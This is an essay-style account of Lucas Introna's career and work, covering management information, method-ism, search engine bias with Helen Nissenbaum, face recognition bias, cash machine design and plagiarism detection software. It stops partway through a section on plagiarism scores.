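# Lucas Introna: career, collaborations and principal works

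## Who is Lucas Introna, and what has his career been?

Lucas D. Introna (born 1961) is a scholar of information systems and a philosopher of technology who has spent most of his academic career at Lancaster University Management School in England. He is best known for a 2000 paper with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on how search engines favour some websites over others. He later studied face recognition, cash machines and plagiarism detection software, looking for the moral and political choices hidden in their designs. In his later philosophical writing, he extends moral consideration beyond humans to all beings, including artefacts.

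His staff profile, Lancaster University's *Professor Lucas Introna*, still lists him as Distinguished Professor of Organisation, Technology and Ethics. The newer membership list in the university's *Centre for Technological Futures* gives his title as Emeritus Professor, so he has probably retired from the chair recently, though neither page has a date for the change.

Information systems is the academic field that studies how organisations build and use computer systems and information. It is usually based in business schools and falls between computer science and the sociology of work. A typical question is why hospital staff abandon a new records system that does everything its designers promised.

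Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things show up for people in experience and practice, and its central figures are Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger. Heidegger's standard example is a hammer. A carpenter at work pays attention to the nail and the shelf and hardly notices the hammer, which Heidegger calls "ready-to-hand". When the head comes loose, the carpenter stops and looks at the hammer as an object with properties. Heidegger thought philosophers had treated this detached way of looking as basic, when it follows a breakdown in the ordinary one.

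Much of Introna's writing in the 1990s applies that idea to offices and software projects. He describes his research as entirely qualitative, mostly phenomenological, and influenced by process philosophy, a family of views that treat change as more basic than stable things.

### From Pretoria to Lancaster

Introna worked with computers before he did research on them. The longer list of his posts in Lancaster University's research directory begins in 1983, with two years as a computer operator and programmer at the University of South Africa. He was a systems analyst, business analyst and project manager at the manufacturer Kentron from 1985 to 1987, and a senior management consultant at Deloitte Touche from 1989 to 1991. He holds a BCom, a BA (Hons), an MBA and a PhD. The Lancaster profile does not include the universities that awarded them or the years.

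Introna became a senior lecturer in information systems at the University of Pretoria in 1991, an associate professor in 1993 and a full professor in May 1995. That September he moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) as a lecturer, a much lower rank, and stayed until August 2000.

Lancaster University's profile of Introna dates his chair from September 2004 and lists no post in the four years between that and the LSE. He must have reached Lancaster by 2002, because he sat on the university's working group on plagiarism in 2002 and 2003, but the profile does not give his rank at the time. Introna (2005), *Claudio Ciborra's way of being*, lists his affiliation as the Department of Organisation, Work and Technology. The paper was a tribute to Ciborra, a theorist at the LSE who, like Introna, had brought Heidegger into the study of information systems.

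### The involved manager

His earliest articles, from 1991, are applied work on how information technology affects logistics. By December 1993 he had turned to a more basic subject, presenting *Towards a Theory of Management Information* at the Pacific Asia Conference on Information Systems. The *South African Computer Journal* published his "Ideologies of Information Systems and Technology" in 1994. Both titles anticipate *Management, Information and Power: A Narrative of the Involved Manager*, which Macmillan published in 1997 and which drew together his work from this period.

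The book grew out of Introna's disappointment with management theory, which the information scientist Tom Wilson recounts from the preface in his Information Research review, *Management, information and power*. After finishing his MBA, Introna worked as a manager and tried to apply what he had learned. The work was messy and difficult to analyze, and however hard he tried to be the manager the theory described, its "eloquent models seemed to crumble" in the daily business of getting the job done.

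He concluded that the models misrepresented managers. In his view, a manager is always in the middle of things, with commitments, habits, allies and unfinished business, and mostly knows what to do next from this everyday familiarity. He or she can never stand back from a situation, as the textbook manager does, to gather information, compare the options and pick the best. Managers do sometimes analyse a situation deliberately, much as the carpenter sometimes has to stop and inspect the hammer.

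Wilson names four thinkers who helped Introna build the alternative. Heidegger supplied the account of being already involved in a world. Hans-Georg Gadamer, Heidegger's student, was the main modern theorist of hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. He held that readers can understand a text only because they bring some prior understanding to it. The others were W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms), and Stewart Clegg, a sociologist of power in organisations. After the introduction, the book's six chapters cover, in order, the manager's involvement in the world, information as understanding, the derivation of "management" from *manus* (Latin for "hand"), power as a network of force relations, the managing of information, and the implications of these ideas.

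Most of the argument is in the chapters on information and power. On a hermeneutic view, a sales report informs only readers who already understand the business, and two such readers may learn different things from it. Suppose that two heads of department are competing for next year's budget. Each will select, present and query the figures with the budget in mind, without necessarily lying. Introna claims that this is normal, and that managers use information far more as a resource in organisational politics than as an input to rational choice. He therefore argues that students of management information should ask how it relates to power, along the lines of the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, before asking how it relates to rationality.

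If that is right, it is a problem for people who design information systems for managers, because the usual justification for these systems is that better information leads to better decisions. On Introna's account, a new system changes who can see what and who can prove what, and these changes may matter more to the people involved than the accuracy of the data.

Defenders of the textbook can reply that management theory sets out how managers ought to decide, and that one can't refute a prescription by showing that people don't follow it. Introna's own story is a partial answer, since he did try to follow it. He thinks effort could not have helped, because the models require a standpoint outside the situation, which no manager has.

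One former manager's frustration is a good reason to ask how managers behave, but it is weak evidence about managers in general. Introna also drew on better evidence from *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), for which the Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg observed five chief executives. Mintzberg found that their days consisted of short, interrupted and mostly spoken exchanges. This is strong evidence against the picture of the manager as a detached analyst. It is weaker evidence that managers use information mainly as a political resource, because a manager can be too busy to analyse anything without being in a struggle for power.

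Wilson recommended the book to students, researchers and practitioners as an important contribution to the debate over what information is. He thought its phenomenology was a useful antidote to the rational models that had dominated information systems, but he says he already shared Introna's belief that those models had failed, so he was not a neutral judge. His one mild criticism was that some of the arguments showed signs of being "a rough draft", as Introna had called the book. Wilson also published a longer review, *Book Review* (1998), in *Information Processing & Management*.

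### Against method-ism

At the LSE, Introna began writing regularly with Edgar Whitley, a colleague in information systems. In their best-known paper, they apply the argument about managers to the people who build the systems.

Software projects in the 1980s and 1990s relied heavily on methodologies, which are step-by-step procedures for finding out what an organisation needs and turning that into a design. SSADM, which the British government adopted for its own projects, divided the work into stages and specified the diagrams and documents each stage should produce. In *Against method-ism*, Introna and Whitley (1997) gave the name "method-ism" to the belief that a methodology is both necessary and sufficient for a system to succeed. People who hold this view also assume that developers see the value of a methodology and prefer to work with one.

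Their main objection to method-ism is that method comes from understanding and so cannot replace it. For example, a method might instruct developers to list the main entities about which a business must keep records. A developer who knows the business can do this well. One who doesn't will still produce a list that looks fine, but can't use the instruction to work out whether a "customer" is the person who orders, the person who pays or the household they both belong to.

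The other part of the argument is about how methodologies are used, and it draws on Heidegger and the American philosopher of technology Don Ihde. A methodology is a kind of tool, and people pick up a tool when it is ready-to-hand, meaning it fits into what they are doing without their having to think about it. A methodology that doesn't fit breaks down in the middle of the work, and developers under pressure to finish put it aside. Introna and Whitley went further and argued that methodologies tend to break down because of how they are designed. If so, managers who respond to an ignored methodology with more training or stricter enforcement have misunderstood the problem.

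This is not an argument against methods as such. Developers with long experience may know a method so well that it is as ready-to-hand as a carpenter's hammer, and the argument is no reason for them to stop using it.

It also barely addresses two defences of methods. First, organisations often want a method for reasons that have little to do with insight. A shared procedure lets one team take over from another and lets an auditor check the work, even if it helps nobody understand anything. Second, a method might be one way novices come to understand. Hubert Dreyfus, an American interpreter of Heidegger whose work Introna lists among his influences, described how learners start from explicit rules and leave them behind as they become expert. If so, understanding need not always come first, though this is a much weaker claim than method-ism.

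The following year, Whitley looked for evidence by collecting qualitative material from the developers of successful websites. In *Method-ism in practice* (Whitley, 1998), he reported that they did not use methods as intended, and took this to show that a developer needs some prior understanding before a method is useful. Their success is good evidence that faithful use of a method is not necessary. But because the sample included only successful sites, it cannot show that faithful use is not sufficient, which would require projects that followed a method faithfully and failed. Nor can it show that prior understanding makes the difference, which would require developers who lacked it. Whitley was also one of the two people who had proposed the theory he was testing.

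The 1997 paper, published in *Information Technology & People*, won an award for excellence from its publisher, MCB University Press, and another journal reprinted it by invitation. Lancaster University's entry *Information Technology and People (Journal)* lists Introna as associate editor from 1996 to 2000. He and Whitley edited a special issue of the journal on Heidegger and information technology in 1998, then wrote a critique of laboratory experiments as a way to study information systems.

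The partnership continued after Introna left the LSE. The bibliography of IFIP WG 8.2, a working group on information systems and organisations, lists work the two wrote with Niall Hayes in 2005 and 2006. Hayes also wrote with Introna about plagiarism, and their 2005 paper on the subject concerns the different expectations of academic work among students from different cultures.

### A journal for ethics and information technology

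In the late 1990s, more of his writing was about ethics. He published a paper in *Metaphilosophy* in 1997 on why an information society needs privacy, and another on privacy with Nancy Pouloudi in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 1999. He and Whitley wrote a study guide, *Sociology and Ethics of Information Systems*, for the University of London's external students in 2000.

The most lasting product of this turn was the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, which began publication in 1999. Jeroen van den Hoven, a Dutch moral philosopher, was editor-in-chief. His co-editors were Introna, Nissenbaum and Deborah Johnson, whose textbook *Computer Ethics* had helped to define the subject in the 1980s. Van den Hoven, Introna, Johnson and colleagues (1999) opened the first issue with a three-page *Editorial*. The journal's current *Aims and scope* commits it to maintaining a dialogue between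 moral philosophers and specialists in computing and communications.

Introna was the only one of the four who came from information systems. The journal's advisory board had the same mixture of backgrounds. It included moral philosophers such as Richard De George, but also Geoff Walsham, a leading interpretive researcher in information systems, and Lucy Suchman and Steve Woolgar, who study science and technology as social practices. The journal suited Introna, who wanted to do ethics by looking closely at how particular systems work, and he later published his main paper on the ethics of face recognition there.

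It is unclear whether Introna still edits the journal. Lancaster University's *Ethics and Information Technology (Journal)* dates his editorship from 1998, when the founders were presumably preparing the first issue, and gives no end date. The journal's own list, *Editors*, names him as a co-editor, but it is undated and parts of it are old. For example, it places Nissenbaum at New York University, which she left years ago for Cornell Tech, so the list is weak evidence that he still does editorial work for the journal.

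### Standing in the field

Introna was an unusual figure in information systems, a field whose leading American journals long preferred surveys, experiments and statistical models. According to Lancaster University's record of his activities, he was nevertheless an associate editor of *MIS Quarterly* in 2004 and of *Information Systems Research* in 2008, probably the two most prestigious journals in the field. In 2019 he held the same role at *Organization Science*, a leading journal of organisation studies. He also published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2012 and 2021. An associate editor typically chooses the referees for a submission and recommends a decision to the senior editors, so it mattered for philosophical papers that someone in that role could follow their arguments.

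His closest community was Working Group 8.2 of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), the group whose bibliography lists his papers with Whitley. It has been the main gathering place for researchers who study information systems by qualitative means. With Ojelanki Ngwenyama and Michael Myers he introduced the group's 1999 conference volume, on information technology in organisational processes. In 2016 he chaired its conference in Dublin and co-edited the proceedings, *Beyond Interpretivism?*

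The title of that volume was pointed, because the group had become known for interpretivism, which explains a system through the meanings that people attach to it. The other editors included Wanda Orlikowski and Susan Scott, the two scholars most closely associated with sociomateriality, the view that the social and the technical take shape together in practice rather than interacting as separate things. Introna had by then come to a similar position. His Lancaster profile also lists an Outstanding Service Award from IFIP.

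At Lancaster he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Technology and Organisation and joined the university's research ethics committee in 2005. He headed the Department of Organisation, Work and Technology from 2007 to 2010, and was then the management school's associate dean for research until 2016. His last large public role was on the business and management sub-panel of the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF2021), where he and other scholars graded research in their own field. The United Kingdom runs this assessment of all its universities every few years and uses the results to distribute public money.

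## What did he and Helen Nissenbaum argue about search engines?

Introna did his best-known work while at the LSE, with Helen Nissenbaum, his co-editor at the new ethics journal and then a lecturer at Princeton University's Center for Human Values. Introna and Nissenbaum (1999) first made their case in a Princeton working paper, *Sustaining the Public Good Vision of the Internet*. In January 2000 they presented it to engineers in *Defining the Web*, published in the IEEE magazine *Computer*. That summer *Shaping the Web* appeared in *The Information Society*, a journal for social scientists. Later writers mostly cite *Shaping the Web*, which a Routledge collection on computer ethics reprinted in 2007.

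They argued that search engines raise political as well as technical questions, because they systematically leave out some sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. Few people were saying this in 2000. Scholars often expected the Web to give everyone a hearing, as Laura Granka recalls in *The Politics of Search* (2010). Granka, the most detailed critic of Introna and Nissenbaum's paper, worked in user experience research at Google when she wrote her retrospective.

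### How a page came to be found

In 1999, whether strangers could find a new web page depended on how search engines indexed and ranked it. Indexing determines whether an engine holds the page at all, and ranking determines where the page appears in the results.

At Yahoo, which was then a directory of sites sorted into categories, human editors did most of the indexing. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a contemporary summary of their paper, reports that Introna and Nissenbaum found the editors' criteria vague and inconsistently applied. By one estimate, a submitted page had about a one in four chance of getting in. Its chances improved if it had many links to and from other sites, or if the editors thought the category had too few sites.

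AltaVista, Lycos and HotBot used crawlers, or "spiders", programs that read a page, follow its links and collect what they find. The companies kept the details secret, but as far as Introna and Nissenbaum could tell, a crawler was likely to pick up a page with many incoming links, especially from sites that themselves had many.

Most engines then showed ten results on the first page, and web designers competed hard for those places. The engines kept their ranking rules secret, but a page apparently ranked higher if it contained many keywords, had them near the top of the text, and had links from many other sites.

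Suppose a patients' group and a drug company both have pages about diabetes. Newspapers and suppliers already link to the company, and it can pay someone to place the right keywords on its pages. A crawler will probably find the company's site sooner, and the engine will rank it higher. Links help with both, so the company benefits twice from the same advantage. More people then see the site, some of them link to it, and those links count in later crawls and rankings. This can happen without anyone at the search engine favoring drug companies.

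According to the paper's figures, as reported in the Wilson Quarterly, no search engine indexed more than 16 percent of the Web's estimated 800 million pages. The leading engines together covered 42 percent, which left 464 million pages that none of them indexed.

The figures came from a 1999 study in *Nature* by Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles, which the press had reported carelessly, according to a feature in the magazine ONLINE. The 800 million pages were only the "publicly indexable" ones, which exclude pages behind a password, for example, so search engines missed an even larger share of the whole Web.

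But low coverage alone doesn't show bias. If the engines had picked their 16 percent at random, the patients' group and the drug company would have had the same chance of being included. The case for bias depends on the claims about links, and the evidence for those was weaker because the companies would not say how their systems worked.

### Why they called this political

Nissenbaum had already written about bias in computer systems with Batya Friedman in 1996. Diaz's Stanford honours thesis on the politics of Google, *Through the Google Goggles* (2005), summarises their framework. They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. One of their examples was the software that travel agents used to book flights. The airlines that owned it had a motive to favour their own flights. The software also showed only a few flights per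 screen, which is a source of bias even if nobody intends it.

The ten places on a page of search results work in much the same way. On this view, a search engine's rules are political because they distribute a valuable opportunity to be heard, and whether they distribute it fairly doesn't depend only on what the designers intended.

In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism* (2006), the law professor Eric Goldman accepted most of Introna and Nissenbaum's description of search engines but rejected their complaint. He argued that search engines are media companies and that bias is a beneficial result of fitting content to their users. In the version of the article on InformIT, he points out that people choose which factors a ranking formula includes and how much each counts. Staff also intervene manually. In November 2005, for instance, Google responded to searches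 for the word "Jew" with a special notice that called the results offensive and linked to an explanation.

James Grimmelmann, another legal scholar, examined the demand for "search neutrality" in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011). He counted eight things the phrase might mean and thought none of them worked. For example, he argued that treating all websites equally makes no sense because people use a search engine to tell websites apart.

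These are good arguments against anyone who wants an engine with no bias, but they are weaker against Introna and Nissenbaum, who objected to the direction of the bias. One can accept that engines have to rank pages and still object when the ranking rewards sites for being rich. Their use of the word "unfairly" is harder to defend, because a page may have few links either because nobody has found it or because it is bad, and a count of links doesn't show which. Diaz concluded that the real question is which bias people should prefer.

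Goldman also thought the worst effect of bias was that the top result gets nearly all the attention, and he predicted that personalised search would soon end this by giving different people different top results. According to Figueroa's *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026), Google introduced personalisation in 2004 and had extended it to everyone by 2009. In a 2011 blog post, Goldman admitted that he had expected the worry about bias to die down and was surprised to find it perhaps stronger than ever.

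The top place still matters a great deal. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, report that studies of eye movements and clicks have repeatedly found that people give most of their attention to the first result. Personalisation may spread that attention among more sites, since different people can see different first results, but in each search one site still gets most of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics* raises a different objection to personalisation, that remedying a lack of objectivity with more subjectivity is paradoxical and may be bad for democracy.

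### The Web as a public good

The idea of a public good in *Shaping the Web* is closer to a public square than to the economist's definition, which covers things like street lighting that nobody can be stopped from using and that one person's use doesn't diminish. The Web's architecture was open, and much of the support for its growth came from people who valued that openness. If search engines mostly lead people to big sites, the Web does less for society than it could. That loss falls on everyone who benefits from an open Web, as well as on the owners of the sites that are left out.

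Diaz thought Introna and Nissenbaum had been too quick to assume that the Web was democratic. Granka likewise asked researchers to separate what search engines do from what the Web is already like. If a few sites already attract most of the links, an engine that favours them may be reflecting an inequality it did not create. But it may still make that inequality worse, which would be enough to support Introna and Nissenbaum's argument.

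The UCL Press chapter *Does Google shape what we know?* offers a more fundamental reply. It grants that nobody outside Google can check how the ranking works, and that Google has something like a monopoly of attention. But it argues that it is hard to see what the engine could be biasing people towards, other than their own preferences. Links and clicks work as votes. The chapter calls this "auto-demo-cracy", in which a machine rules but its users determine the outcome.

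I don't think this meets the objection, because people can vote only for pages they have seen. Introna and Nissenbaum were worried about exactly this kind of counting, where earlier rankings have influenced the votes. The chapter also calls the mechanism neutral, which is true in that no editor picks the results for each search, but people still have to decide what a good result is. Coghlan and colleagues note that Google has given its human assessors a 168-page document on how to judge results. Search companies use such judgements to tune their rankings.

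### Why they doubted the market

According to Granka, Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that a bad search engine would lose its users to a better one. They thought that searchers lacked real choice between competing engines, and that most people would click the first useful result and stop looking. They also expected a market to favor mass tastes over quality and diversity.

Someone who gets ten decent results also has no way of knowing about the page the engine left out, so they have no reason to switch. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had made a similar point in 1998, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. They expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of consumers", and thought the market would probably tolerate less blatant bias.

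Granka answers that searchers are more careful than this. In the experiments she cites, researchers secretly reversed the order of the results, so that the tenth came first. People spent longer looking, clicked on more results and on ones further down, and were more likely to rephrase the search. She also cites a survey in which more than 60 percent of searchers used more than one engine.

The experiments are good evidence that people notice poor results on a page. The market argument also needs evidence that people notice when results are missing, which the experiments don't provide. Granka also concedes that a new engine has to spend heavily on computers before it can compete.

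Figures in the UCL Press chapter *Does Google shape what we know?* support Introna and Nissenbaum's argument about competition. The chapter puts Google's share of searches at about 92 percent worldwide and 86 percent in the United States. It calls the company's claim that the competition is "just one click away" true in principle but misleading in practice.

Still, Google seems to have won most of its users by giving them what they wanted, so the market arguably served searchers well. Google was under no similar pressure to serve the patients' group, which isn't its customer.

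### What they asked for

According to The Wilson Quarterly, Introna and Nissenbaum wanted search companies to disclose their underlying rules in full, and wanted "more egalitarian and inclusive search mechanisms". According to Granka, they also wanted public oversight. Disclosure was supposed to show searchers how the results were skewed and site owners what they had to do to be found.

Granka replies that the general principles of ranking are already in textbooks, and that companies hide only the exact weights. Publishing those too, she argues, would help spammers far more than ordinary searchers, few of whom would read them. This is a strong objection, because people were already manipulating rankings with much less information. She also worries that rivals would copy the best formula, so a site that ranked badly on one engine would rank badly on all of them. That seems less likely, since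 by her own account a good engine also depends on expensive machines and a constant supply of data about what users click.

She makes one large concession, that partial disclosure or regulation could be useful if it stopped search engines from passing off paid results as ordinary ones, or otherwise putting profit ahead of relevance. This was a reasonable worry, since in 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over rival services in its search results.

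The European Union's Digital Services Act has since reduced some of the spam problem. As Figueroa describes it, the act requires very large search engines to assess the risks they create, allow audits and give approved researchers access. Auditors can examine a system without publishing details that would help spammers. This is much closer to public oversight than to full disclosure. In the United States, by contrast, a federal court in *Search King v. Google* (2003) treated Google's rankings as opinions that free speech law protects, which is close to Goldman's view of search engines as editors.

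### From directories to Google and AI answers

*Shaping the Web* never uses the word "Google", as Diaz points out, although it does discuss PageRank, Google's method of scoring a page by the number and importance of the pages that link to it. Google had less than 5 percent of the market in 2000.

The details about Yahoo's editors and the coverage figures are now out of date. By 2008 the Web had a trillion documents, by the count Granka cites, and a single search could match millions of them, so being indexed does little for a page ranked four-hundredth. Most of the exclusion now happens in the ranking, and Introna and Nissenbaum's argument about ranking has held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2008 chapter by Diaz, who observed that the pages with the highest PageRank tended to belong to large, famous companies such as Amazon and eBay. Granka cautions that critics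 overrate PageRank, since Google was already using more than 200 signals.

Her best point is about how to measure the problem. Critics had mostly shown that a few sites get most of the traffic on the Web as a whole, but that may only reflect what most people like. She proposed looking at individual searches instead. Big sites might dominate the results for "obama" while smaller ones do well for "obama health care plan". But she said nobody had done this research, so in 2010 her point was not yet a defence of Google.

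Some recent work does look at individual searches. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025), which cites Introna and Nissenbaum on commercial and political pressures, submitted left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral versions of each query to the news sections of three search engines. However, it studies political slant and factual quality. Testing the original claim would require comparing how rich and poor sites of similar quality fare in the same search.

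Search engines have also begun to write answers. Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into Bing in 2023, and Google followed with AI-written overviews. Figueroa, a legal scholar who cites *Shaping the Web* for the point that ranking is never neutral, treats this as a new stage in which machines produce text instead of retrieving it. His chapter is a conceptual map of the law and does not measure bias.

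When a search engine looks up pages and summarises them, indexing and ranking still determine what goes into the summary. The reader may get one paragraph instead of ten links, so sites probably compete harder for a place than they did in 2000. When a model answers from its training alone, there is no ranked list to inspect. In that case, publishing the ranking rules would not help the patients' group, and Introna and Nissenbaum's demand for disclosure would have to extend to the training data.

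## What did his studies of face recognition, cash machines and plagiarism software show?

After the papers on search engines, Introna turned to systems that sort people. He studied them using disclosive ethics, an approach that reveals the moral and political choices hidden in a technology's design.

The idea of disclosive ethics came from the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey. Brey (2000) complained that most writing on computer ethics dealt with how people use computers and neglected the moral role of the machines. He cited Introna and Nissenbaum's work on search engines as an example of the kind of study that was missing. Introna (2005) developed his own version in *Disclosive ethics and information technology* and applied it to face recognition.

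Introna describes designing a system as closing a series of questions. Somebody decides how much detail of a face to store, or how similar two faces must be to trigger an alarm, and hardly anyone questions the decision afterwards. To reopen these questions, an ethicist starts from the technical details, works out which people each decision favours and which it leaves out, and then follows the decision into the airport or police station where it takes effect. As with search engines, a system can disadvantage people without anyone intending it.

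### From a face to a score

Introna had done much of the groundwork on face recognition a year earlier with David Wood, a surveillance researcher at Newcastle University. Their paper *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance* (2004) explained how these systems worked at the time.

Face recognition software finds the face in a camera image, adjusts it to a standard form and reduces it to a short string of numbers called a template. In FaceIt, a leading product, a template could be as small as 84 bytes, about the size of a line of text. The software compares the template with those in a database and scores each pair for similarity. If a score passes the threshold the operators have set, an alarm goes off and a person checks the match.

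Introna and Wood concentrated on how an algorithm reduces a face to 84 bytes, which requires it to treat some details as irrelevant. Some algorithms recorded how a face differed from a standard face computed from a collection of samples. Others measured the distances and angles between points such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Introna and Wood expected both kinds to do better with unusual faces. If most of the samples are white, for instance, a black face will differ more from the standard and should be easier to pick out.

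The companies kept their code secret, so Introna and Wood looked for evidence in the US government's Face Recognition Vendor Test of 2002. Ten companies entered, and the main database held photographs of 37,437 Mexican applicants for US visas. With the false accept rate set at 1 percent, the best system put the right person first in 73 percent of searches. For faces photographed outdoors, the best systems reached only 50 percent. Performance fell by about five percentage points for each year between the two photographs being compared, and by two or three points each time the database doubled in size.

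The differences between groups surprised the testers. The top systems recognised men more often than women, by six to nine percentage points. Introna and Wood also report rates of 78 percent for men and 79 percent for women on the best single system, which seems inconsistent with that range. Older people were easier to recognise than younger ones, with average recognition rates of 62 percent for people aged 18 to 22 and 74 percent for those aged 38 to 42.

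A database of Mexican applicants could not be used to compare ethnic groups, so Introna and Wood relied on a 2003 study by Givens and colleagues, who found that one family of algorithms recognised Asian and African American faces more easily than white ones. They also confirmed the age difference, but not the sex difference.

### Why a few points could matter

Introna and Wood admitted that differences of five or ten points look trivial, and they had no field study of a working system to show otherwise. Instead, they described a hypothetical airport where the system produces so many false alarms that the operators raise the threshold. There are then fewer alarms, but a larger share of them are for people whose faces the software recognises most easily. The operators know that the system is now strict, so they trust an alarm over their own eyes, and any prejudice they already have about who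 looks suspicious makes them trust it more.

They had one anecdote to support this, from the airport in Fresno, California. An executive at the system's supplier told a magazine that the system gave about one false alarm for every 750 passengers. One of the first people to set it off was a man who "looked as if he might be from the Middle East". The FBI detained him, and he missed his flight and spent the night in a hotel.

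The anecdote fits the second half of the scenario, in which people defer to the machine, though they had little reason to. At one false alarm per 750 passengers, an airport with 7,500 passengers a day would get ten false alarms a day, and on most days no wanted person would pass through. But a single case can't show that the algorithm was more likely to pick out this man than anyone else.

The first half also has a gap, because the figures from 2002 and 2003 concern how easily a system recognises someone whose photograph is in the database. A false alarm happens when the system mistakes someone whose photograph isn't there for another person. An unusual face might well be easier to recognise and harder to confuse with anyone else's, in which case Introna and Wood's "easy" groups would have fewer false alarms.

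Later government tests measured false alarms directly. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the tests, reported how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms varied between demographic groups. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, and women more often than men. Failures to recognise the right person differed much less between groups, usually by a factor of less than three. Some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed hardly any gap in false matches.

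So Introna and Wood were right, at least about many systems, that black and Asian people would face more false alarms, although their evidence didn't establish this. The rates from 2002 are now out of date. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), deep neural networks have transformed the technology over the past decade, and the best systems now rarely fail on good photographs. The remaining errors can still do great harm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, there had been at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. Her case is much better evidence than the Fresno story that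 people will believe a match over what they can see.

Introna and Wood also worried that people would be unlikely to notice small biases. They called face recognition a "silent" technology because a company can add it to existing cameras, it needs no cooperation from the people it scans, and only a few experts understand the statistics. They pointed out that a town holds consultations before a motorway is built through it, but not usually before cameras are installed. They asked for research on bias and on systems in use, and for strong legal limits on sharing people's face templates without due process.

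Introna returned to the subject with Nissenbaum in a 2009 policy report for New York University, which Lancaster reissued as *Facial Recognition Technology A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* (2010). They distinguished tasks for which the technology seemed ready, tasks that needed better technology or procedures, and problems that looked intractable. The technology already worked well for checking a person against one stored photograph in controlled conditions, but it did not work well for picking a stranger out of a crowd, and they doubted that it would in the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong, since police in London regularly scan crowds.

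### Cash machines

The paper with Wood also used a much simpler example, the cash machine, which Introna studied further with Louise Whittaker in "Power, Cash, and Convenience" (2006). To use a cash machine, a customer has to see the screen, read it, reach the keys and remember a PIN. Lancaster University's *Addressing the Inherent Biases in Automated Systems* sums up the finding as an assumption that the user is able-bodied. A blind customer can go into the branch instead, but as Introna and Wood noted, banks were closing branches and starting to charge for service at the counter. Those decisions had nothing to do with blind people, but they made a small exclusion in the design larger. The case is more convincing than the one about face recognition, because it is clear who can't use the machine without measuring error rates. The remedy is also fairly simple, and many machines now have a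 headphone socket and spoken instructions.

### Students and their sources

Introna's research on plagiarism software examined his own workplace, the university. His main collaborator was Niall Hayes, a colleague at Lancaster. They began by surveying students on two master's courses about cheating at their previous universities, in *Alienation and Plagiarism* (Hayes and Introna, 2003). They collected 46 questionnaires from one course and 57 from the other, and held group discussions with 22 students from the first and one from the second. They then published the work in a journal as *Cultural values, plagiarism, and fairness* (Hayes and Introna, 2005).

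Many of the overseas students had hardly ever written an essay. The Chinese students estimated that they wrote one in their whole undergraduate education. An Indian student said that examiners gave more marks for repeating the textbook word for word than for paraphrasing it. At Lancaster, these students had to read and criticise many sources in a second or third language.

Many students coped by patchwriting, the American writing scholar Rebecca Howard's term for copying a passage and then deleting some words, changing the grammar or substituting synonyms. Hayes and Introna considered it a legitimate step in learning to write academic English. They warned that Turnitin, which compares students' essays with a large database of texts, would report it as plagiarism.

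The questionnaire results do not support a simple cultural explanation. Among both the British and the Chinese students, 56 percent admitted to copying a few sentences without a reference, as did 57 percent of the Greeks. The figure was 75 percent for students from the rest of Asia, but the percentages fit a group of only about five people. The British group seems to have had about 16. The big differences concerned exams, where 79 percent of the Greek students and none of the British ones said they had helped someone else cheat.

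The numbers are small, and the students were answering people who taught some of them, one of whom collected the forms at the door. But if the numbers are roughly right, many British and overseas students did the kind of copying that Turnitin is designed to detect. If the software flags one group more often, the reason may be that the groups copy differently.

Hayes and Introna (2005), in *Systems for the production of plagiarists*, argued that universities which introduce detection software with the wrong assumptions can unwittingly turn international students into "plagiarists". A £215,000 grant from the Higher Education Funding Council for England then paid for three years of work with Edgar Whitley, including fieldwork in Greece, India and China.

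The Greek part of this work led to *On sociomaterial imbrications* (Introna and Hayes, 2011), a long-term case study of teaching and assessment in Greek public universities. Introna and Hayes concluded that when universities leave detection to software, they wrongly treat some students as plagiarists and clear some who did plagiarise.

### What the software matches

To see how this could happen, suppose a source contains this 12-word sentence: "The new railway brought cheap coal to towns that had burned wood." A simple program might look for any four consecutive words that also occur in the source. The sentence contains nine overlapping four-word strings, starting with "The new railway brought" and "new railway brought cheap" and ending with "that had burned wood".

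A student who copies the sentence exactly will match all nine strings. Changing the fourth word, "brought", to "carried" breaks the four strings that contain it and leaves five. Changing the eighth word, "towns", to "places" breaks four more, so only "that had burned wood" still matches, even though the student has taken the same idea from the same source in almost the same words. If the program ignores matches shorter than five words, one change near the middle of each copied stretch may hide it.

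Turnitin's method is a trade secret, but Introna (2016), in *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, reconstructed its general logic from published algorithms and some preliminary experiments. The software strips out spaces and formatting, converts overlapping groups of characters into numbers, and keeps a sample of those numbers as the document's "fingerprint". Because it keeps only a sample, a small change in the right place can hide a copied passage, while heavy editing elsewhere may not.

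The railway sentence supports part of Introna's claim, that the software detects a way of writing rather than dishonesty itself. Someone who copies all 12 words and cites the source may score higher than someone who changes two words to hide the copying. In Introna's phrase, the software often detects the difference between "skilful copiers and unskilful copiers".

The example can't show that the unskilful copiers are mostly second-language students. Introna's argument for this is plausible, since these students often lack the vocabulary and grammar to rework a passage. He also cites research in which people new to academic writing kept longer fragments of their sources. But the article gives no detection rates by first language, and Introna says only that a disproportionate effect on non-native speakers is one potential outcome. Lancaster University describes this effect as an established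 finding, a stronger claim than the 2016 article supports. Chatbots have probably weakened the effect, because anyone can now use one to reword a copied paragraph in seconds.

### What the score does to writing
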